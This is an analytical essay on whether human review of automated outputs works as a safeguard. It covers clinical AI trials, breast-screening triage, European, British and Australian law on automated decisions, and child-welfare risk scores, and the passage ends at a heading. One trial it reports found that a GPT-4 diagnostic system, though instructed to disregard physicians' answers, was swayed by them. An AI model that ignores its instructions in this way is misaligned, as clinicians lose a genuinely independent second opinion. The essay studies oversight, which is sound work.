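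Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Of these physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis first and 43 wrote their own answers before consulting it. The model then listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the model's analysis first. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, though the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

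This isn't strong evidence for showing the output first. The model alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians generally gained by following it. The 75% baseline came from the initial answers of the physicians who judged before seeing the output, and some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Consulting the model raised their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

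The trial also found that the physicians' answers influenced the model's, even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the clinician and the system each record one before either receives the other's.

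*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. An examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's result could therefore add a suspicious finding, but it couldn't lead either radiologist to dismiss one during the initial reading. However, this arrangement still requires two radiologists to read every mammogram, and clinicians at the consensus meeting may still defer to the AI.

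### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

Hospitals short of radiologists want to reduce the number of readings as well as catch cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and to show radiologists what it had found. The control group had standard double reading without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women, 19 of whom they excluded from the analysis.

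The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate, so the trial met its standard. The result is still compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

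An earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises found that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the reading workload fell by 44%. This is much better evidence than any of the laboratory studies, because it comes from ordinary screening, with follow-up long enough to count many of the cancers that readers missed. It supports using this system in a programme like Sweden's, but not removing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

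The trial tested triage and detection support together, so the contribution of each is unknown. None of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnosed, though Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

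### Physicians who use language models

Evidence on language models comes mostly from written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians who had conventional resources, half of whom could also use GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues found a larger gain on the same cases, which suggests that a structured way of working helps, although more of their participants had used such models before.

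Unlike those two trials, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians with planted errors. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in the capabilities of language models, writing prompts and evaluating answers critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

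*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The flawed set's average includes three cases without planted errors. If physicians did equally well on those cases with either set, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

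All the participants had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It does show that a hospital can't rely on such a course alone for protection.

The 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings about a language model's reliability. Its 72 trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings seem useful, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Clinicians would also have to learn when to distrust the traffic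 light, which is itself an automated output.

One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against large-scale copying, but they don't show whether those physicians would have caught a serious error.

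### When a clinician and a system beat the better of the two

Most studies compare clinicians' performance with and without a system. A hospital that relies on human review also needs to know whether clinician and system together do better than the system alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

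Later research in medicine supports this. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found positive results in about 86% of them. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinician-AI pairs seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. These findings are compatible because most studies compare the pair only with unaided clinicians or make no such comparison. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

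Simple arithmetic shows why beating the system is difficult. Suppose an output is either right or wrong, and the system is right in a share *a* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects a share *w* of the right ones. The pair's accuracy is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

A clinician and the system together are more accurate than the system alone only when (1 − a)d is greater than a × w, where a is the system's accuracy, d is the share of wrong outputs the clinician corrects, and w is the share of right outputs the clinician rejects. If the system is right 90% of the time, d must be more than nine times w. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times w, so a clinician who rejects 3% of the right outputs must correct more than 57% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy.

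For example, the invented system in the study by Dratsch and colleagues was right in only 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. Applying the radiologists' success rates to that mix of correct and incorrect outputs gives an overall accuracy of about 71% for the most experienced group, barely better than the system alone, and 62% for the least experienced, which is worse. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, whereas a hospital should weigh them as it did when it set the cut-off.

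### Why results differ

Laboratory studies contain far more disease and errors than ordinary work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effect of high prevalence with a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In the MASAI trial, screening found about six cancers per 1,000 women. If eight women per 1,000 had cancer and an AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist who read 250 mammograms a week would encounter a missed cancer about once every five weeks, which is a very different job from watching for an error in every third case.

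Workloads also differ. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had over 12 minutes per case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) opens with a nurse who receives a page at two in the morning about a patient who looks well, after the same system has already produced several sepsis alerts that shift. Even if she is an excellent judge of sepsis, she may have no time to assess the patient.

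Written cases probably underestimate clinicians because they give the physician and the model the same information, which leaves the physician little to add except reasoning. At the bedside, a nurse can see that a patient is confused or has stopped eating. Hart's contribution depended on seeing the catheter, so a vignette that already mentioned it could not have measured what he added.

Clinicians also need feedback to learn when a system is unreliable. An endoscopist can immediately examine the tissue that the software has marked, but a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, and a nurse who dismisses an alert at the end of a shift may never learn what happened to the patient. Without that information, a clinician can come to trust a system without good reason after a run of correct outputs.

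### Evidence on loss of skill

Human review also depends on clinicians keeping the ability to work without the system. The only direct evidence Sánchez found that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Researchers studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI detection. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

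The two periods lasted three months each, and nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. Differences between the patients in each period, or a change in how doctors chose when to use the AI, could explain some or all of the fall. The study doesn't show that the loss lasts or that it happens in other specialties.

AI may benefit patients overall even if it does erode endoscopists' unaided skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also in Sánchez's review, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A department that always has the software available might accept some loss of unaided skill, but it could not then claim that its endoscopists are as good a safeguard as before when the software misses something or breaks down.

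### Whom to choose and how to prepare them

The reviewer should have independent evidence, enough experience to interpret it and time to use it. For a ward alert, this is often the nurse caring for the patient. A response nurse gets more practice with alerts but knows each patient less well. The hospital could have the response nurse sort the alerts and call the bedside nurse before dismissing any of them.

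Inexperienced readers of scans should record their own opinion before they see the output, since they are the most easily misled. Experienced readers may not need to do this for every image, but their department should test them to find out. Seniority alone is a poor qualification, because the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study often followed wrong suggestions.

Training should cover the specific ways the system fails, such as giving reassuring scores when blood results are late. Clinicians should also practise on cases with planted errors and learn the answers immediately afterwards. No trial described here tested such practice as training, so the case for it depends on clinicians getting little feedback in normal work.

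### A test before deployment

Abdelqader and colleagues list mandatory human review as one safeguard for risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions, and advise hospitals to monitor how often clinicians override outputs. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a nurse who rejects 5% of alerts may be rejecting correct alerts and accepting false ones. A hospital should check whether its reviewers catch errors before relying on them to do so.

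The invented hospital could test its deterioration alert in a simulated shift, since nobody should plant errors in the care of real patients. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores first establish what happened to a set of past patients. The testers then mix correct outputs with known errors, including false alerts and patients who deteriorated without triggering one. Where possible, they draw these from the period when the alert ran silently. The nurses also need the information they would have at the bedside, so an actor or a colleague supplies the patient's appearance and answers.

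Each nurse works through some cases with the system and, after several weeks, comparable cases without it. The testers record separately what she thought the output meant, what evidence she looked for and what she did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the system's wrong suggestion. The testers can use the same rule to count how often nurses followed an error. A nurse's performance without the system helps to separate errors caused by deference from those she would have made anyway.

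The testers then repeat the exercise at a higher workload. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Six alerts an hour | Twelve alerts an hour | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts correctly dismissed | 60% | 65% | At least 40% |
| True alerts wrongly dismissed | 5% | 28% | At most 10% |
| Deteriorating patients whom nurses escalated although no alert fired | 54% | 33% | At least 50%, the rate without the system |

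With a cut-off of 10%, the hospital expected 400 true alerts and 1,300 false ones, and it was willing to make eight unnecessary visits to find one more deteriorating patient. If clinicians reviewed six alerts an hour, they would save 780 visits but miss 20 patients, equivalent to 160 visits. At twelve an hour, they would save 845 visits but miss 112 patients, equivalent to 896 visits, so the hospital would do better to visit every flagged patient. It should set the limit at six an hour, unless further tests support a higher number, and provide enough staff to keep to it.

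A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often nurses catch errors. If 20 nurses are each shown two planted errors and together catch 24 of the 40, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. The range is wider if a few nurses account for most of the misses. The hospital should compare the lower end of the range with its limit, and it can share test cases with neighbouring hospitals to get a larger sample.

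The clinical safety officer should commission the test, and clinicians from another hospital should choose the errors it contains and hold the answer key. The vendor can describe known failures but shouldn't see the test cases, because it gains if the hospital passes. Ward managers should receive only group results, since nurses who fear discipline will behave differently in the test. The medical director decides what to do with the results, and the board's quality committee sees them in full.

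Human review should not count as a safeguard against a given kind of error if reviewers catch fewer such errors with the system than without it, or if the lower end of the range falls below the agreed limit. Nor should it count if rejecting correct outputs does more harm than the corrections prevent, or if the nurses pass only at a workload the ward can't maintain. The result can differ between kinds of error, so a nurse may be a good safeguard against false alerts but a poor one against missed alerts.

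After a failure, the hospital has to remove human review from the protective measures in its hazard log and judge the remaining risk as if nobody were checking. Management can then narrow the alert's use, add a second reader who doesn't see the output, hire staff or decline to deploy the system. The nurse still cares for the patient, but the safety case can no longer rely on her to catch the software's mistakes.

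The hospital should repeat the test after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system on the same kind of screening data. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists read each mammogram with the highest score, so an update can change who gets a second reader even if the protocol stays the same. The hospital should also repeat the test when a new group of reviewers starts or the workload increases. Even if nothing else changes, it should retest the nurses without the alert once a year, because a gradual loss of skill would not show up in the system's performance figures.

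## Choosing and preparing the officials who read outputs

A caseworker who reads a score has much the same task as a nurse who reads an alert, but a public agency also faces the legal question of who made the decision. If the caseworker contributes nothing of her own, a court may conclude that the system made it. In Europe, that conclusion affects whether the decision is lawful and the agency's obligations to the person concerned.

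### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an agency to avoid the article by having an official sign each decision.

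SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

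The court disagreed and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the applicant, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

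The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the scoring works.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a question of fact: what lenders did with the score. The same score might be mere advice to a bank that often lends to people with low scores. The legal status of a public agency's software can therefore depend on how closely caseworkers follow it. Suppose a contractor scores benefit claims for fraud risk, and caseworkers suspend nearly every claim above the cut-off. The contractor's score could then be a decision, which is unlawful unless the claimant explicitly consents, a contract with the claimant requires it, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes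 strong. An agency that doesn't know how often its staff depart from a score can't tell whether the ruling applies to it.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with a test of the official's involvement, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

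The Act also relaxed the rule, so most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation provides certain safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health information. A British council that let software decide on home care from residents' medical details would need either their explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful.

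The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, sets out five criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
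- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Someone has to review each decision before the organisation applies it, and designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

If a British council copied the earlier home-care role map for an invented city, neither assessor would clearly meet all five criteria in an ordinary case. The care assessor reads every result but cannot override any, while the senior assessor can override results but checks only a sample. The council could let the care assessor change results, or have the senior assessor review each case before the award takes effect.

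In the ICO's view, a system isn't making a decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A program that adds up sixty answers about washing and eating also applies fixed rules, but it evaluates a person's circumstances and determines a public benefit, so a careful council would assume that the rules on automated decisions apply. The ICO may still revise its position, because the guidance was a draft for consultation. The guidance will inform a statutory code, according to the overview page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

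The 2025 Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than for other public bodies, which need an official who actually reviews the case. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official who could have intervened but never did would be enough to keep the decision out of that category.

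It is harder to tell whether a review was genuine. In 2019, the ICO advised organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). The second condition matters because a high rate of agreement, like a nurse's override rate, is hard to interpret on its own.

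Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases with a system that is right in 950 of them, and staff in both accept 950 outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 931 | 903 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 19 | 47 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 19 | 47 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 31 | 3 |

Two hypothetical offices each agree with an automated system 95% of the time. Staff in Office A catch most of its errors, while staff in Office B override it almost at random and leave the public worse off than the software alone would. An agency can tell the offices apart only by independently checking a sample of cases, including some in which the official agreed with the system.

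Some evidence suggests that many organisations would fail such a check. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reports inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO also spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. This evidence is about employers, and public agencies could be doing better or worse.

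### Assisted decisions and the duty to inquire

Under the British test, the special safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once an official is meaningfully involved, even if the system's recommendation largely determined the result. A claimant may therefore have fewer specific rights if an official reads a misleading score than if nobody reads it.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the common law can fill part of this gap. He relies on a 1970s dispute about grammar schools, which select their pupils. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, a new council decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the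 original plan.

When the minister's direction came before the courts, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he lacked the information he needed to call the council's decision unreasonable.

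Huq would apply the same duty to an authority that relies on a system's recommendation. If the recommendation materially influenced the decision, the authority should have learned the facts of the claimant's case and also inquired whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. How much it has to find out would depend on the legislation and on how heavily its officials rely on the output.

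This extension is sensible because a council can't judge how much weight to give its fraud score without knowing whether the score is wrong in one case out of fifty or one in three. The duty falls on the authority as a whole, so a caseworker wouldn't have to run her own validation study, but someone in the agency would have to run one and tell her the results.

But the duty is limited, because courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court said that further inquiries may be sensible or desirable without being legally required. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, and the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant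 information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. This would help a claimant challenging an official who had wide discretion but relied on a score.

Three hypothetical councils use the same fraud score. The first never asked for an error rate, the second read the vendor's validation report, and the third tested the score on its own claimants. Under rationality review, a court might well find against the first. The second would probably win, even if the vendor had tested the score on a very different population. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq discusses, questions whether this standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, since information about reliability matters more as reliance grows. Huq's approach would be easier for a judge to adopt, but Craig's would do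 more for the second council's claimants.

### Australia and decisions that require judgement

European and British law restrict decisions made without a human, or attach conditions to them. Australia has gone further towards letting a computer exercise judgement. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, at a cost of more than A$50 billion a year. A 2026 bill to reform the scheme allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* quotes the definition, which covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming "a state of mind". An official forms a state of mind when, for example, she is satisfied that an applicant meets a condition.

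There is a good case for automating some of the scheme's work. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) reports about 660,000 claims a day, far more than staff could check before payment. UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, accepts that a computer may be faster and more reliable for decisions that only require a calculation. It objects to automating decisions that have no single right answer, such as what support a person needs, because someone has to weigh the circumstances.

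New Zealand drew its line at that point. In May 2026 its parliament passed a welfare bill that widened automated decision-making, and the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) promises to use it only where decisions are straightforward and require no discretion. (Its definition of straightforward will matter a great deal, since someone has to decide whether two people who share a house are a couple.)

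Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that an automated NDIS decision would be harder to review. The Human Technology Institute (2026), which he co-directs, had raised the same objection in a submission in May, along with concerns about the effect on the agency's staff. Staff had already heard of plans to reduce their role. Lyons (2025) reports in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* that an internal briefing described support plans that a program would generate and staff could not change.

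Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). It received Royal Assent the next day, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from People with Disability Australia. The part on automation took effect a week later. It includes protections and requirements for how the agency automates decisions, but the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no final Senate amendments on automation.

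The Act permits automation but doesn't require it, so its effect will depend on which decisions the agency automates. An independent review must examine the amendments, alongside another review due to start in October 2027. It must consider matters including appeal rights and outcomes for participants, but automation is not explicitly listed. The government is also developing a general framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a disastrous automated debt-collection programme, recommended better governance of such decisions. More recently, an aged-care tool that assessors could not override has drawn complaints. It would have been more prudent to settle the framework before extending automation to judgements about disability support.

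EU countries can also authorise automated decisions by law, but under the SCHUFA ruling such a law must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the decision. It is therefore important to know what the humans do when they intervene.

### Experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs at a school. They saw a prediction of how each teacher would perform and other evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

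Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. In each, people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. But they compared two sources of advice, so their finding doesn't show that people resist bad advice. It fits the earlier evidence that physicians defer to wrong advice from human experts too.

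The second experiment also tested selective adherence by varying whether the teacher with the poor prediction belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it matched the stereotype, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This is a serious problem for human review because an official who corrects the system's errors for some groups but accepts them for others can introduce discrimination even if the system had none.

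The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of a risk model that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. The experiment could not test this explanation, because every civil servant had lived through the scandal. Their training or the nature of their work might also explain the difference. If the scandal does explain it, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal, and an agency would have to use training to keep them alert.

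### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Hypothetical decisions have no consequences for the participants, so evidence from real work is especially valuable. The best-studied case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model that the child-welfare agency in and around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. The tool uses administrative records to give the screener a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the child is to be removed from home later.

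For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the ones the model should have produced. It found that screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

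The finding is strong evidence against the idea that officials simply follow a score. Nobody told the screeners that the scores contained errors, and they were making decisions about real children. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's history in the agency's records, so a score that didn't fit it would have looked odd.

This study defined an error as a departure from the model's own correct calculation. Screeners could notice that a family with a long record had a strangely low score, but they would find it much harder to notice a flaw that affected every score, such as a target variable that reflects past decisions to remove children as well as the danger those children were in. The study therefore supports relying on officials to catch faulty inputs in single cases, but provides much less evidence about faults in the model itself.

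Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied a wider kind of correction in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They analysed four years of decisions from the same agency and interviewed screeners. If the agency had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners deciding, the difference was 9 points. The screeners said they assessed the whole situation and adjusted for what they believed the tool got wrong.

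The 20-point figure comes from a simulation, since the county never let the tool decide by itself. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Researchers can't easily tell which decisions were right, because an investigation affects whether the child is later removed. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy was less clear than the effect on the gap. The study shows that officials can counteract a system's disparities, whereas the second Dutch experiment showed people reinforcing a stereotype. Each agency has to measure which of these happens among its own officials.

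In a more recent field experiment, *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child-protection workers in the United States could see a risk score when choosing which reports to investigate. Children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers had access to the score, and this was not because the workers simply followed it. The random assignment makes this better evidence of benefit than the Allegheny studies. But the experiment tested one tool with trained staff who discussed the reports, which may be a more favourable setting than a benefits office with a long queue.

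### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that governments have relied on human oversight without checking that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

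Green first challenges the policies' assumption that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, citing research in which they mostly could not. People often followed bad predictions and overrode good ones, and did both in ways that disadvantaged particular groups. Asking for "meaningful" involvement doesn't solve this if nobody knows how to achieve it.

His second claim is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can point to the official who has the last word to justify adopting a tool it could not defend on its merits. When the tool causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame that official. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret, partly because the score would not determine the sentence. The court did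 not require evidence that judges could tell reliable scores from unreliable ones.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for this kind of decision and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

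The Allegheny findings are the most direct evidence against Green's first claim, because screeners there noticed wrong scores. But Green doesn't need the claim to hold everywhere. His proposal would let an agency keep its reviewers only if it produced evidence like Allegheny's. The findings count against banning or abandoning human oversight, but he advocates neither.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that legislators put people into automated processes for several reasons besides catching errors. A person can keep a service running when the software fails, slow down a process that moves too fast, or treat a claimant with respect. An official who corrects few scores may still do these things well. That is a good reason to keep her, but the agency should then say which job she is there to do and not list her as a safeguard against wrong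 scores.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, shares much of Green's scepticism about individual overseers but puts more hope in institutional design. He recommends measures such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions, having them decide collectively and limiting their terms. These could make oversight more effective, but they too would need testing.

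A practical objection is that the proposal holds automated systems to a standard that ordinary administration never meets. Few agencies have tested whether their caseworkers make good decisions unaided, and claimants may suffer from inconsistent decisions while an agency runs a trial. Adjusting Green's rule to the harm an error could cause would answer much of this objection. An agency could start using a system that sorts incoming post and check a sample afterwards. Where a wrong output could take away someone's income or child, the agency should run the kind of test described for the hospital's alert, with past cases and known errors, before it counts human review as a protection. The test should include officials working without the system, so that the old way of deciding is tested too.

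### What an official needs to question an output

As on a hospital ward, the best reviewer is usually someone who has information the system lacks. In home care, that is the assessor who visited the resident at home. A reviewer at headquarters who sees only the sixty answers can check the arithmetic, but not whether the resident understated her difficulties out of pride. Any second reviewer should be able to telephone the resident.

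The reviewer needs to know how often the system is wrong, and for whom. A single accuracy figure is less useful to a caseworker than knowing, for example, that three in ten fraud flags are mistaken, and six in ten for people with irregular earnings. The agency should calculate these figures from its own cases and update them when the software changes.

The caseworker also has to see the inputs. The Allegheny screeners could doubt a score because they could compare it with a family's records. If the system uses fixed rules, the screen can show exactly which answers put a resident in band four instead of band five. That may not be possible with a learned model, but the screen can still show what data the model used, how old the data are and what is missing. A caseworker can then spot an error, such as one month's wages counted twice, without understanding the model.

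Officials can use their training only if they have enough time for each case. Suppose a caseworker has 60 flagged claims to review in a working day of seven and a half hours, or seven and a half minutes for each. If reading the file and making one phone call takes fifteen minutes, she can properly review 30 claims and can only sign the other 30. Under the ICO's criteria, those 30 are probably solely automated decisions, however the agency classifies them. The agency has to reduce the number of flags, hire more reviewers or provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

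Finally, disagreeing with an output must not be harder or riskier for the official than agreeing with it. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding an output. Formal discipline is not the only pressure to agree. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed child-welfare workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* and found that organisational pressures and incentives influenced how far the workers relied on the tool. If an official must write a page to depart from a score but can accept it with one click, the extra work encourages her to accept it.

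The agency can require a short reason whether an official agrees or disagrees with the output, and its supervisors can examine a random sample of both kinds of decision. When a decision turns out badly, they should judge it by what the official knew at the time and how carefully she considered it. A screener who closed a high-scoring report after speaking to the child's doctor may have done her job better than a colleague who opened an investigation because of the score. The agency should also leave the rate of agreement out of performance targets, since such targets would reward officials for rubber-stamping outputs or changing them arbitrarily.

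## Deciding who may override or suspend the system

A reviewer who notices a wrong output can correct it only if she has the authority. Since 1 November 2025, Australia has withheld that authority from the people who assess older residents for help at home. These assessors visit or telephone an applicant and record in detail what the applicant can and cannot do, but they must accept the level of continuing home support the software calculates, even if they are sure it is wrong.

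### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

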